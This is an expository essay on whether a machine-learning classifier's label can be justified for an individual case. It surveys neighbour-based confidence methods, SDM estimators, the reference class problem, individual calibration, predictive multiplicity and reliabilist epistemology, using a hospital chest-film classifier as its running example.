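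Their theorem gives two thresholds. The classifier's label agrees with the Bayes-optimal label (the most common label among identical inputs) above the higher threshold and disagrees with it below the lower one. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues object that the theorem relies on a strong assumption, roughly that an input clearly closer to the dense part of one class is more likely to belong to that class. They add that every input might fall between the two thresholds, and that the result holds with high probability over inputs rather than for each one.

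Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, which Papernot and McDaniel published the same year, finds the training examples nearest to an input in every layer of the network and counts how many have a different label from the one being tested. Suppose the label being tested is "pneumonia", and the method finds ten neighbours in each of three layers, four of which have a different label. It compares this count with the counts for calibration films, each computed using the film's true label. If 12% of those films have a count of four or more, "pneumonia" gets a credibility of 12%. This is conformal prediction with the count as the nonconformity score, so its coverage guarantee is again an average over inputs.

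### "I know", "I may know" and "I don't know"

Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020), in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, base their approach on the philosophical theory that knowledge is justified true belief. They treat a network's label as its belief and look for a justification among the training examples. Nobody knows whether the label is true when the network produces it, so they require only that the belief be justified.

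Their system, called an epistemic classifier, first computes the support for a new film in a few chosen layers. The support in a layer is the set of labels of all training films within a distance ε of the new one in that layer. It then combines these sets into a justification. If any layer has no neighbours, the justification is empty. Otherwise, it contains every label that appears in at least one layer's support. The system adds one of three statements to the network's label:

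| Justification | Output |
|---|---|
| Contains only the network's label | "I know" |
| Contains the network's label and others | "I may know" |
| Is empty, or does not contain the network's label | "I don't know" |

If the neighbours in an early layer are all labelled pneumonia but one neighbour in a late layer is labelled normal, the output for "pneumonia" is "I may know". A single neighbour with a different label is enough to prevent "I know", so the system will rarely give that output in a region with noisy labels.

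When ε is close to zero, no film has neighbours, and every output is "I don't know". As ε grows, the share of "I don't know" can only fall and the share of "I may know" can only rise. Once ε is large enough, every neighbourhood contains films of every class, and every output is "I may know". The share of "I know" is therefore highest in between. Virani and colleagues choose ε to maximise this share on validation data, and set no limit on the error rate. In their test on artificial clusters, the maximum share fell from about 100% to about 44% as the overlap between clusters increased.

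They compared this method with a threshold on the softmax score, set so that both methods answered similar shares of ordinary inputs. They then altered the inputs with an adversarial attack. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of inputs the method answered (with "I know" or a softmax score above the threshold), and the second is the accuracy of those answers.

| Data | Softmax, ordinary inputs | Epistemic, ordinary inputs | Softmax, attacked inputs | Epistemic, attacked inputs |
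|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 62% / 99.8% | 59% / 99.7% | 85% / 2.6% | 0% / no answers |
| Traffic signs | 47% / 100% | 49% / 99.9% | 63% / 6.4% | 14% / 1.5% |
| Artificial time series | 91% / 99.6% | 90% / 100% | 24% / 56.2% | 34% / 94.2% |

The two methods performed about equally well on ordinary inputs. Checking the neighbours helped on images altered by an attack, especially the digits, where the softmax threshold accepted 85% of the altered images and the epistemic classifier accepted none. But the epistemic classifier still marked its predictions for 14% of the altered traffic signs as "I know", and almost all of those predictions were wrong.

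Random noise could also make the system's "I know" answers less accurate. On data about the stability of power grids, 99.2% of the answers marked "I know" were correct for ordinary inputs. With uniform noise added, the system still answered "I know" for 33% of inputs, and only 74% of those answers were correct.

### Similarity, distance and magnitude

*Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (Schmaltz, 2026) replaces the softmax function with one that also takes the training examples into account. An earlier version appeared in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification* (Schmaltz, 2025). The newer method adds a small trained network, called an adaptor, to a language model whose weights stay fixed. For each text, the adaptor compresses the model's internal state into 1,000 numbers and computes a raw value *z* for each label.

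The method calculates two further numbers for a new text:

- Similarity, *q*, is the length of an unbroken run of good matches. Starting from the nearest training example, the method counts examples until it reaches one that the adaptor labels wrongly or labels differently from the new text.
- Distance, *d*, compares the new text's distance to its nearest training example with the same distance for calibration texts. If 90% of the calibration texts in each class are farther from their nearest training example, *d* is 0.9. If the classes give different shares, the method uses the lowest.

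The magnitude is the raw value *z* itself. The new function, called SDM after its three parts, is

score of label *i* = (2 + *q*)^(*d* × *z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ (2 + *q*)^(*d* × *z*ⱼ).

If two labels have raw values of 3 and 1, the ordinary softmax score of the first label is 88%. Its SDM score at *d* = 0.9 is over 99.9% with 98 matches and 78% with none. If the text is farther from the training data than any calibration text is, *d* is 0 and both labels get 50%, whatever the raw values are.

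The SDM estimator uses these scores to decide which labels to issue. For a target accuracy of 95%, it works as follows:

1. For every calibration text, reduce *q* if the score of the predicted label is low. The reduced value is the smaller of *q* and (2 + *q*) raised to the power of that score.
2. Choose a cutoff and keep only the calibration texts whose reduced *q* reaches it.
3. Among the texts kept, take each class separately and find the score that 95% of its texts reach for their true label.
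4. If this score is at least 0.95 for every class, use the scores as thresholds. Otherwise, raise the cutoff and repeat from step 2.
5. For a new text, issue the predicted label only if its reduced *q* reaches the cutoff and its score reaches the threshold for that label.

If no cutoff passes, the estimator withholds every label.

Schmaltz tested the SDM estimator with two language models, Phi-3.5 (3.8 billion parameters) and Mixtral (47 billion). One task was to decide whether film reviews were positive, and he repeated it on social media posts, which the adaptor had not seen in training. Another task was to decide whether short statements were true. The training statements came from templates, and a language model wrote the 245 test statements. The table compares the SDM estimator with a 95% threshold on the softmax score of a similar adaptor. It gives the accuracy of the issued labels,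 then the share of texts that got a label.

| Test | Phi-3.5, softmax | Phi-3.5, SDM | Mixtral, softmax | Mixtral, SDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 99% / 84% | 99% / 68% | 99% / 87% | 99% / 74% |
| Social media posts | 85% / 9% | 100% / 1% | 87% / 10% | 95% / 2% |
| True or false statements | 87% / 41% | 100% / 12% | 89% / 42% | No labels issued |

The softmax threshold missed the 95% target on both unfamiliar test sets, while the SDM estimator withheld nearly all its labels there. The labels it did issue were 100% correct, but there were few of them. Twelve per cent of 245 statements is about 29, and all 29 being correct is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true error rate of nearly 10%. With Phi-3.5, the estimator also issued only the label "true".

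Once Schmaltz lowered the target to 94%, the estimator labelled 19% of the statements with Mixtral, and 96% of those labels were correct. But only 80% of the roughly ten statements it labelled "false" were false.

### What the SDM estimator proves

The method borrows its main argument from conformal prediction with a separate threshold for each class. If every threshold is above one half, no text can have more than one label above its threshold, because the scores add up to 1. If the calibration and test texts are also exchangeable, at least 95% of texts in each true class get the right label on average. Schmaltz says real tasks may rarely meet these conditions across all the data, and he uses the search for a cutoff to find a region that approximately meets them. But the search uses the same calibration texts that set the thresholds, so the conformal argument no longer applies exactly.

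Even an exact guarantee of this kind would not show how far a reader can trust a particular label. Suppose the region contains 1,000 true statements and 20 false ones, and the estimator labels 95% of each correctly. It then labels 50 true statements and 19 false ones as "false", so only 28% of its "false" labels are right. Requiring the score itself to reach 95% should help, but there is no proof that 95% of labels with such a score are correct. In *Supervised Fine-tuning for Geometry-aware Instruction-following*, which builds on this method, Schmaltz acknowledges that the score can still be overconfident on unusual data.

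That study asked language models to put the last three words of a sentence in order and used SDM estimators to judge whether the models had succeeded, with a target accuracy of 99%. In 15 of the 30 combinations of model and test set, the estimators issued no judgements. In one other combination, their accuracy was only 94%. They issued judgements most often for an untrained Gemma model, covering 63% of sentences on two of the three test sets. That model almost never got the order right, so nearly all of those judgements must have been that its answer was wrong.

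The appendix to Schmaltz's main paper gives a more cautious version that accounts for the number of similar calibration examples. It assumes that this effective number grows with the reduced *q*. Schmaltz also states that no method of this kind can stay calibrated under every distribution shift, and that the estimator can't detect a change in the relation between texts and labels without outside information.

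### When the neighbours share the mistake

The main objection to all these methods is that a distance learned by a network reflects the network's mistakes. If the network represents a film incorrectly, it may place that film near examples from the wrong class, which will then appear to confirm the wrong label.

Suppose the hospital's network relies on features that look different on portable films. It places a new portable film at a point with 200 neighbours, all of which it labels healthy. Of these neighbours, 194 are fixed-machine films of healthy patients and six are portable films of ill patients. A random film that lands at this point has a 97% chance of coming from a healthy patient, but every portable film there belongs to an ill patient. The smoothness bound would give a chance of at least 0.82 that the new patient is healthy. That bound is valid for the average film at this point,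 since the network has discarded the difference between the two groups, but not for a patient whose film is known to be portable.

One reply, from Virani and colleagues, is to combine a layer near the input with one near the output. An image that an attacker has altered may have the wrong neighbours in the late layer, but it often keeps its original neighbours in the early one. When the two layers conflict, the method does not answer "I know". This worked on the digits but not on 14% of the traffic signs. Virani and colleagues also acknowledge that distance in early layers often doesn't match similarity in meaning, which they call their most crucial difficulty.

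Another reply is that known mistakes can serve as a warning. In the SDM estimator, the run of matches ends at the first training example that the adaptor got wrong. If the six ill patients are scattered at random among the 200 neighbours, the run averages about 28 examples. The cutoffs in Schmaltz's experiments ranged from 52 to 134, so the estimator would usually withhold the label. But if the training set contained no portable films, no nearby mistakes would end the run. The distance *d* might still show that the film is unusual, unless the network has learned to ignore what makes it unusual.

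The hospital can also use closeness as a score and certify a threshold on separate labelled films, as in the section on selective prediction. The guarantee holds even if the distance is misleading, but it bounds only the selective error, which is an average over all issued answers. The doctor can also look at the neighbours herself. If she sees that nearly all of them came from the fixed machine, she has a reason to discount them that she could not have learned from the 97% alone.

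### A distance that nobody trained

Using a fixed formula for distance can avoid a network's mistakes. *COMPLEX* (Majhi, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) does this for shapes such as clouds of points. The method joins points at increasing distances, varies how densely packed they must be, and records how connected pieces and holes appear and disappear. It then converts this record into a list of numbers without training a network.

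The classifier averages the lists of numbers that describe the training shapes in each class, then assigns a new shape to the class with the nearest average, called a centroid. These centroids are only estimates of the population centroids. Suppose that, with high probability over the training sample, every estimate is within a distance *e* of its population centroid. Using the population centroids instead would then change the new shape's distance to each class by at most *e*. So if the nearest estimated centroid is closer than every other one by more than 2*e*, the same class also has the nearest population centroid. With *e* = 0.05 and distances of 0.50 and 0.62, the gap of 0.12 exceeds 2*e* = 0.10, so the prediction is certified.

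The theorem therefore guarantees that more data would not change the label, but the label may still be wrong, because the nearest-centroid rule may be wrong even with unlimited data. On Orbit5k, a collection of 5,000 point clouds in five classes, the certificate covered 8.3% of test cases. The rule was right on 84.7% of these, compared with 63.3% of all cases. On NCI1, a set of molecules, the certificate covered 54.0% of cases, and the rule was right on 67.8% of these, compared with 63.6% overall.

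A refined bound, which considers only the errors that affect the new shape's distances, covered 26.9% of Orbit5k cases with an accuracy of 85.9%. Neither version certified any predictions on six of the 11 datasets, including MUTAG, where the rule was right 87.0% of the time. The theorem also requires that the formula for converting shapes into numbers be fixed independently of the training sample, but in the experiments the researchers chose some of the formula's reference points from that sample. They suggest splitting the data to avoid this but did not test it.

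Majhi and colleagues also tried a certificate based directly on closeness. Under certain conditions, their method guarantees a minimum distance between training shapes with different labels. A new shape gets a certified label if its nearest training example is less than half that distance away. The certificate shows that no example with a different label is as close and that small changes to the shape would not change its label, but again it does not show that the label is right.

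On Orbit5k, this certificate never covered more than 1.5% of test cases and usually covered none. Replacing the guaranteed minimum distance with the actual one did not raise coverage above 1.5%. For a typical test shape, the closest example of the second-nearest class was only about 10% farther away than the closest example of the nearest class.

Copying the label of the nearest example was at most 78% accurate, while a classifier that combined information from many training examples was about 91% accurate using the same lists of numbers. Majhi and colleagues also tried to certify the second classifier by calculating how far a shape could change before its label changed. The typical certified radius was about a millionth, far smaller than the change caused by moving a single point.

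## Is there a correct probability for a single case?

When a doctor learns that 97% of a film's neighbours come from ill patients, she learns the frequency of illness in a group that the hospital chose. The same film belongs to many other groups, and the frequency may be different in each. The reference class problem is how to choose the group, called the reference class, whose frequency we apply to the single case.

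### One man, several survival rates

Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, uses an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. William Smith, a 40-year-old American and heavy smoker, wants to predict whether he will be alive in 15 years. Suppose an insurer has followed 40,000 men from the age of 40, with 10,000 in each row of this table:

| Men aged 40 | Alive 15 years later |
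|---|---|
| Non-smokers who exercise | 98% |
| Non-smokers who do not exercise | 92% |
| Heavy smokers who exercise | 90% |
| Heavy smokers who do not exercise | 72% |

William is a 40-year-old man who smokes heavily and exercises. The survival rate is 88% for all 40-year-old men, 81% for heavy smokers and 94% for men who exercise. All three figures are accurate, and he belongs to all three groups.

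Most people would choose the 90% in the third row, because that group matches William in both respects. Hans Reichenbach made this a rule in 1949, recommending the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. But as with the hospital's films, narrower groups soon become too small to give a reliable rate. Matching William on ten more yes-or-no facts, each true of half the remaining men, would leave only about ten of the 10,000.

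The narrowest class contains only the person in question. In 1991, officers at New York's John F. Kennedy Airport arrested Charles Shonubi with 427.7 grams of heroin, and the court had to estimate how much he had smuggled on eight trips. It first multiplied 427.7 by eight, but the resulting sentence was overturned for lack of "specific evidence". The next estimate used data on 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport. Buchholz notes that the court could also have used all smugglers at that airport, or even toll collectors at the George Washington Bridge, because Shonubi worked as one.

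Reichenbach's rule also fails when neither of two classes contains the other. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, discuss a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only ten paid. Nine of the ten former Boy Scouts paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout there, so there are no data on others in both classes. The chance that he did not pay is 99% if we count him as a spectator, 10% as a former scout and 33% as a Canadian.

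In this example, the counts imply that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in all, so at least one of them was both a scout and a Canadian, and Alfred is the only person who is both. If 20 people had paid, the counts would not determine whether he had.

Salmon proposed splitting the data only on attributes that change the frequency, and stopping when no further attribute does. However, as Roth and Tolbert point out, no finite dataset can show that every possible further split would leave the frequency unchanged.

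### What the number could mean

If William's probability of survival were a fact about him, the reference class would only be a way of estimating it. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) reviews what such a fact could be. On the frequency view, a probability is a share of a group, so it applies to William only if the group's members are identical in all relevant respects. On the personal view, it describes the odds at which someone would bet on his survival. The personal view always gives a number for a single case, but people with different information may give different numbers. Some philosophers instead treat probability as a propensity, a tendency of the situation itself, much as arsenic has a tendency to kill. Dawid objects that these philosophers offer little guidance on measuring a propensity except through frequencies.

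He gives the example of Karl, who is about to take a statistics exam. We could estimate his risk of failing from his results in other subjects, or from other students' results in statistics. Both estimates are reasonable, but they will usually differ. If we know all the results, we should use Karl's ability and the difficulty of the exam together, but it is far from obvious how.

Dawid knows of little evidence that a person's risk settles at a fixed value as we learn more about them. Such evidence would be hard to collect, because the group of matching people shrinks with each added detail until only one person is left. With enough detail, the probability might even become 0 or 1. He concludes that a risk is always relative to the information used, and that objective individual risks do not exist. He still considers it useful to state a probability for one person, provided that the forecaster's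 earlier probabilities have matched the outcomes.

### Calibrated forecasters who disagree

But two models can both match past outcomes and still give the same person different probabilities. Suppose one model uses only smoking and gives smokers 81% and non-smokers 95%. Another uses only exercise and gives men who exercise 94% and those who don't 82%. Both are perfectly calibrated on the insurer's data, but William, who smokes and exercises, gets 81% from the first and 94% from the second.

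Stricter tests can expose such models. In Dawid's example, it rains every other day. A forecaster who always announces 50% is calibrated, and so is one who is always right. If we check only every second day, the 50% forecaster fails. Similarly, the smoking model fails if we check it only on smokers who exercise, because it gives them 81% and 90% of them survive.

Dawid extends this to every subset one can select using the forecaster's own information. If two forecasters have the same information and both pass all these tests, the difference between their probabilities must shrink to zero as the number of cases grows without limit. This comes close to defining a correct probability, but it does not determine William's probability. A forecaster could change the probabilities for any finite number of people and still pass, because the tests concern only the long run. Also, no method is guaranteed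 to pass the tests however the future turns out.

### Equally accurate classifiers

Equally accurate classifiers can also give the same person different labels. Marx, Calmon and Ustun studied this in 2020 under the name predictive multiplicity. They measured ambiguity, the share of cases that at least one competing model labels differently.

When two classifiers give different labels, at least one of them is wrong, so they cannot disagree on more cases than the sum of their errors. Two classifiers that each have a test error of 1% can disagree on at most 2% of the test films. But those disagreements may all be in one group. If each classifier makes 80 errors on the hospital's 200 portable films, they could disagree on 160 of them.

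In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) measured how often similarly performing networks disagree about an image. For each combination of five types of medical image and four network designs, they trained 50 networks that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. All but two of the 1,000 networks were statistically indistinguishable from the best in their set when compared by Clopper–Pearson intervals. At least two of the 50 networks gave different predictions for 1.2% of the blood cell images with one design, and for 50% of the breast ultrasounds with another.

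"Indistinguishable" is a weak claim here because the ultrasound test set had only 156 images. Networks of one design differed in accuracy on that set by up to 16 percentage points. A more sensitive test, which compares errors image by image, found differences between many of the networks. By that test, only 12% of the other networks of one design were still indistinguishable from the best one on the abdominal CT test images.

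In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) used COMPAS, a dataset of American defendants for predicting reoffending. They used an algorithm to list over two million small decision trees of comparable accuracy, which gave conflicting predictions for about 52% of people. Even a set of just 500 trees, trained in the ordinary way with varied data and settings, gave conflicting predictions for 48%.

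A person counts toward the 52% if even one of the two million trees gives them a different label from the rest. Frohnapfel and colleagues therefore propose a conflict ratio for each person, the share of models that give the less common label. It ranges from 0 to 50%. They argue that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report performance for specific persons, and that the conflict ratio would be one way to do so.

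The ratio depends on which models one includes. In an experiment on predicting employment, Frohnapfel and colleagues included models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best. They also found that training every model on the same data hid much of the disagreement. In an artificial dataset where half the cases were close to coin flips, models trained on the same sample mostly agreed even on those cases. Training just 200 models on resampled data revealed most of the disagreement.

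A high conflict ratio is a good reason to send an X-ray to a radiologist, but a low one does not show that the label is right. Lockfisch and colleagues found X-rays that their networks consistently mislabelled. The ratio is also not a probability of illness. If 30% of the models label a patient ill, that figure describes the models and their training.

### Calibration for every individual

Instead of comparing models, we could require a forecaster to be calibrated for each person separately, but data cannot confirm that it is. Imagine two worlds. In the first, every man who smokes and exercises has a 90% chance of surviving. In the second, whether each of these men will survive is already settled at age 40, and a random 90% of them will. If no man appears in the data twice, both worlds produce exactly the same kind of data. But William's correct probability is 90% in the first world and either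 0 or 100% in the second.

Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, prove a version of this for numerical outcomes, such as the length of a hospital stay, where each forecast is a whole distribution. Individual calibration requires that, for each patient, the stay has a 10% chance of falling below the forecast's 10% point, a 50% chance below its median, and so on. A deterministic forecaster, which always gives the same forecast for the same patient, achieves this only if it gives the true distribution.

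Suppose a test uses a finite dataset to decide whether to approve a deterministic forecaster. If inputs never repeat, there is another data distribution, with a fixed outcome for each patient, under which the test approves the forecaster at least as often even though the forecaster is badly wrong for every patient. No learning algorithm can therefore guarantee individual calibration, because its guarantee would serve as such a test.

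A randomised forecaster can avoid this result. Suppose a patient will stay for six days. The forecaster draws a random number *r* between 0 and 1 and issues a distribution with a fraction *r* of its probability below six days, so six days is the median if *r* is 0.5. Over many draws, six days falls below the forecast's 10% point 10% of the time and below its median half the time. The forecast is calibrated for this patient, but the probability comes from the forecaster's random draw.

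Her six-day stay is not yet known when the forecast is made, so the forecaster can only do this approximately. Very wide forecasts make it easier. If the forecast has a standard deviation of 1,000 days, her stay falls at almost the same point in the distribution whether it lasts six days or ten. A forecaster that uses no information about the patient can therefore be almost perfectly calibrated for every individual and still give her no information about her own stay. Zhao and colleagues address this by also rewarding narrow forecasts during training.

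The advantage of this condition is that it can be tested on a finite sample. Suppose that in 99% of cases, the outcome's position in the forecast is within 0.05 of *r*. The theorem then implies that for at least about 90% of patients, the average gap between stated and actual probabilities is at most 0.15, but it does not identify the remaining patients. A patient who receives only one forecast may get one that is far too high or too low. Averaging many draws to avoid this destroys the calibration.

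In an experiment on predicting crime rates, this training improved calibration in the worst-calibrated fifth of the test data but widened the forecasts. In a simulated bank, it reduced profits when customers applied at random but helped when they could exploit the bank's mistakes, because the bank no longer overrated the same people every time. The method works best when the input almost determines the outcome. Zhao and colleagues leave classification to future work.

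### Insuring the decision

Zhao and Ermon propose guaranteeing the result of a decision even if the probability behind it is wrong. Suppose Alice gains $10 if a medical product works for her and loses $2 if it does not. A forecaster gives it a 50% chance of working, so she expects to gain $4, but she does not trust the 50%. She offers the forecaster a bet. She pays $6 if the product works and receives $6 if it does not. A forecaster who believes the 50% should accept, because the bet is fair at that probability. Alice then ends up with $4 whether the product works ($10 − $6) or fails (−$2 + $6).

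The same method works for any decision with two outcomes. The stake is the difference between Alice's two possible payoffs, here $12, and the forecast probability determines how to split it. The forecaster can also state a margin of error and charge for it. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the charge is 5% of $12, or $0.60, so Alice gets $3.40. This is what she would expect to gain if the true chance were 45%, the lowest value within the margin.

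If the product really has a 10% chance of working for her, the forecaster loses $4.80 on average from this bet. Zhao and Ermon give an algorithm that adjusts the probabilities and margins after each outcome, so that the forecaster's average loss per bet approaches zero over many customers, even if some of them bet only to exploit the forecaster's mistakes. Customers don't have to assume anything about where the cases come from. However, a forecaster that makes many mistakes has to use wider margins, which makes the insurance less valuable.

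Once the forecaster has agreed to pay, Alice's guarantee is certain to hold in her own case. But it covers only her money, and she still does not know whether the product will work. If the true chance is 90%, the bet costs her $4.80 on average. This approach also requires that a payment can make up for the bad outcome, which is reasonable for a delayed flight, as in Zhao and Ermon's simulation, but not for a missed cancer.

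### Can deep networks use very narrow classes?

Buchholz argues that deep networks can sometimes overcome the conflict between narrowness and reliability. He treats each feature of the data as an attribute that narrows the reference class. A traditional model with too many features risks overfitting, which means it memorises the training cases and predicts new ones badly. Leaving features out avoids this but may discard relevant ones.

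As a network grows, its error on new cases first falls and then rises, as the traditional theory predicts. But once the network is large enough to fit every training example exactly, the error often falls again with further growth. One explanation is that the usual training algorithm tends to find solutions with small weights, so irrelevant features have little or no influence. Buchholz concludes that with enough data and many features, a network can use a very narrow class defined by all and only the relevant features.

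He limits the claim to prediction and to certain settings. Training may stop at a poor solution, and slight changes to an input can make many networks give wrong answers. But the argument has a more basic gap when we apply it to one person, because the evidence that a network does not overfit is its low error on new cases, which is an average. The hospital's classifier has a test error of 1% but mislabels 40% of portable films.

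A photograph with thousands of pixels also has a class to itself if we use every pixel. To label it, the network must rely on other photographs, and training determines which ones it treats as similar. Roth and Tolbert therefore say that training a model amounts to finding reference classes automatically, but does not avoid the choice between them. They reject Buchholz's claim because equally accurate networks often disagree. If each network had found the one right class for an image, changing the random starting weights should not change the label.

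Buchholz could reply that the ultrasound networks had only 546 training images, too few to count as big data. The 1.2% disagreement rate for blood cells, with about 12,000 training images, fits his view better. But a low disagreement rate does not prove that any particular label is correct, so his argument gives no guarantee for one person.

### Reconciling two models

Roth and Tolbert accept that data cannot settle the probability for one person. They argue that the problem becomes smaller when a model makes predictions for many people, because a disagreement between two models then shows where to look for errors. Suppose two models differ by more than ε on at least a share ε of people. The procedure, which Roth and Tolbert developed with Scott Weinstein, is:

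1. Divide these people into those who get a higher probability from one model and those who get a higher probability from the other. At least one of the two groups contains a share ε/2 of the population.
2. Find out how often the outcome actually occurs in that group. The models' average predictions there differ by more than ε, so at least one model is off by more than ε/2.
3. Correct that model's predictions for the group, and repeat until the models differ by more than ε on less than a share ε of people.

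Each correction lowers the model's average squared error by an amount of order ε³. This error cannot fall below zero, so the process must end. Roth and Tolbert estimate that it takes about 800 rounds and 34,000 labelled cases, ignoring constant factors, when ε = 5%, confidence is 95% and the models' squared error starts at 0.1 or less. These numbers do not grow with the number of features.

We can try this on the smoking and exercise models, with ε at 5 percentage points. They disagree about William's group, smokers who exercise, where the smoking model gives 81%, the exercise model gives 94% and the actual rate is 90%. The smoking model is further off, so we correct it to 90%. They also disagree about non-smokers who do not exercise, where the exercise model gives 82% and the actual rate is 92%, so we correct that too. The two models now agree to within 5 points on every man:

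| Men aged 40 | Smoking model | Exercise model | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers who exercise | 95% | 94% | 98% |
| Non-smokers who do not exercise | 95% | 92% | 92% |
| Heavy smokers who exercise | 90% | 94% | 90% |
| Heavy smokers who do not exercise | 81% | 82% | 72% |

Both models are more accurate than before, but they still overestimate survival in the last row by 9 or 10 points. The procedure did not examine this group because the models never disagreed about it. A further calibration check would reveal the error, since of all the men to whom the smoking model now gives an 81% chance of survival, only 72% survive. Roth and Tolbert also describe multicalibration, which checks a model against a list of reference classes and corrects it wherever it fails. The list can be long, but rare classes need more data.

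*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested reconciliation in practice. Methods based on it reduced disagreement the most, especially when combined with other corrections. One such correction, local patching, brings predictions closer to the outcomes of similar cases, which reconciliation alone may not do.

The argument answers the worry that a hospital might have to choose arbitrarily between two models that disagree about many patients. The hospital can collect more labels and improve at least one of the models. But the theorem still allows the models to disagree about up to 5% of people, and William may be one of them. They may also agree about him and be wrong. Suppose half the smokers who exercise have an inherited heart condition and a survival rate of 82%, while the other half have a rate of 98%. If neither model uses this condition, both can give William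 about 90%, and comparing them would not reveal which half he belongs to.

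## Does having been trained to minimise error justify a particular answer?

The hospital's classifier labels a new chest film "normal", and a doctor asks why she should believe it. The developer answers that he trained the program to make as few errors as possible and that it gets 99% of test films right. This sounds reasonable, but it runs three claims together:

1. Training explains why the program gives labels like this one.
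2. The program's success in training and testing is evidence that its labels are usually right.
3. The doctor therefore has a reason to believe that this film is normal.

A large network can learn to reproduce diagnoses that were randomly shuffled before training. Its answers would still be explained by training to minimise error, but they would be worthless for new patients. A good test record rules this out, but the doctor's film may still have come from a portable machine, and the program is wrong on 40% of those films. Philosophers and learning theorists disagree mainly about whether a good test record justifies an individual label.

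### What learning theory justifies

The no-free-lunch theorems appear to show that no learning method is better than any other, including minimising training error. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain them with eight kinds of oatmeal bowl, each hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. If we have tasted six kinds, there are four ways the last two could turn out, all consistent with what we have tasted. Whatever a method predicts, it is right about both kinds in one of these four cases, about one kind in two cases, and about neither in one. If the four cases are equally likely, every method is right half the time on average, even one that prefers rules with many training errors.

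Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the theorems treat a learning method as something that takes only data. Many standard methods also take a hypothesis class, which the user chooses using what she already knows. Empirical risk minimisation, for example, picks the rule in the class that makes the fewest training errors. Nobody can prove that it will do well whatever the world is like, only that it will do almost as well as the best rule in the class.

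Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, sets out the reasoning. Suppose that for every rule in the class, the training error is within ε of the true error. Then

true error of the chosen rule ≤ its training error + ε ≤ training error of the best rule + ε ≤ true error of the best rule + 2ε.

The middle step holds because no rule in the class makes fewer training errors than the chosen one. A large random sample probably meets the condition if the class has finite VC dimension.

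For a class of *N* rules and *n* training examples, Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a bound on the expected gap between the chosen rule's true error and the best rule's:

√(ln *N* / (2*n*)).

With a million rules and 10,000 examples, this is about 2.6 percentage points. The bound of 0.17% in the first section was smaller because it assumed that some rule is perfect. If the best rule is wrong on 1% of films and the worst on 99%, minimising training error gives an expected error of at most 3.6%, while maximising it gives at least 96.4%. The developer therefore had a provable reason to minimise training error.

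But this reason depends on the hypothesis class. If every rule in the class is wrong on at least 30% of films, the theorem guarantees only an error close to that of the best rule in the class. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that the choice of class needs its own justification, which learning theory does not supply. If we defend the class by its past success, we have to explain why past success is a guide to the future, which is Hume's problem of induction.

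The theorem also concerns an average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that for any single input outside the training set, the classifier is certain to be right under one possible distribution and certain to be wrong under another. Such bounds also provide little information about large networks (see the first section), so the developer's case rests mostly on the classifier's record on test data.

### Reliabilism

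Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it was produced by a process that usually yields true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) traces its standard form to a 1979 paper by Alvin Goldman. Seeing, remembering and careful reasoning mostly lead to true beliefs, so they justify the beliefs they produce, while wishful thinking and guesswork do not. Goldman left the required share of true beliefs vague, though it can be below 100% and must be well above 50%.

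On this view, nobody has to understand how the process works. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) applies the view to machine learning with an example from the philosopher Richard Feldman. A novice and an expert birdwatcher both correctly identify a bird as a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing, so only the expert's belief is justified, even though the expert could not say exactly how she recognised the bird. A network trained on millions of bird pictures is like the expert because its answer is usually right, even though we can't say which features led to it.

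This is the best argument for the developer's reply, but it establishes less than a certificate does. A reliabilist can say that the doctor was justified in believing the answer "normal" even if the patient turns out to be ill.

One objection is that a good record may not be enough if nobody knows about it. In 1980, Laurence BonJour imagined a man named Norman who is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant but has no evidence of it. One day Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York. The belief is true, and a reliable process produced it, yet most people would say that he isn't justified in holding it. A hospital would be in a similar position if it relied on an excellent classifier that nobody had tested.

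Computational reliabilism, a version of the theory for algorithms, avoids this problem by asking for evidence of reliability. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, groups the evidence into three kinds of indicator:

- technical performance, such as accuracy and tests of robustness
- scientific practice, such as whether the program implements sound concepts and theories
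- acceptance by the relevant communities after debate, replication and trials

Although Durán is a committed defender of reliabilism, he does not think a low test error alone justifies a label. He discusses a network from 2016 that supposedly identified criminals from photographs of their faces with about 95% accuracy. Its creators relied almost entirely on matching facial traits between the training and test data. The network included no concept or theory of crime, and no scientific debate followed that might have supported the result. Durán concludes that accuracy was the wrong indicator in this case.

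### Rare but serious errors

The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that a single terrible error can be enough to stop us calling an algorithm reliable, even if it hardly changes the error rate. Durán's example is the rocket Ariane 5, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4 and had always worked. But Ariane 5 flew differently, and its horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the space the program had set aside for it. If we judged the software only by how often it failed, it would still count as reliable after the crash.

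Durán's reply first separates random errors from systematic ones. A random error might come from a brief hardware fault. He calls this epistemic bad luck, comparing it to a student who understands the mathematics but guesses wrongly on one question. We can test whether an error was random by running the algorithm again under similar conditions. If a random fault affects one run in a million, the chance that it affects two independent runs is one in a trillion, so an error that recurs is almost certainly systematic. If it does not recur, Durán says, we can still regard the algorithm as reliable.

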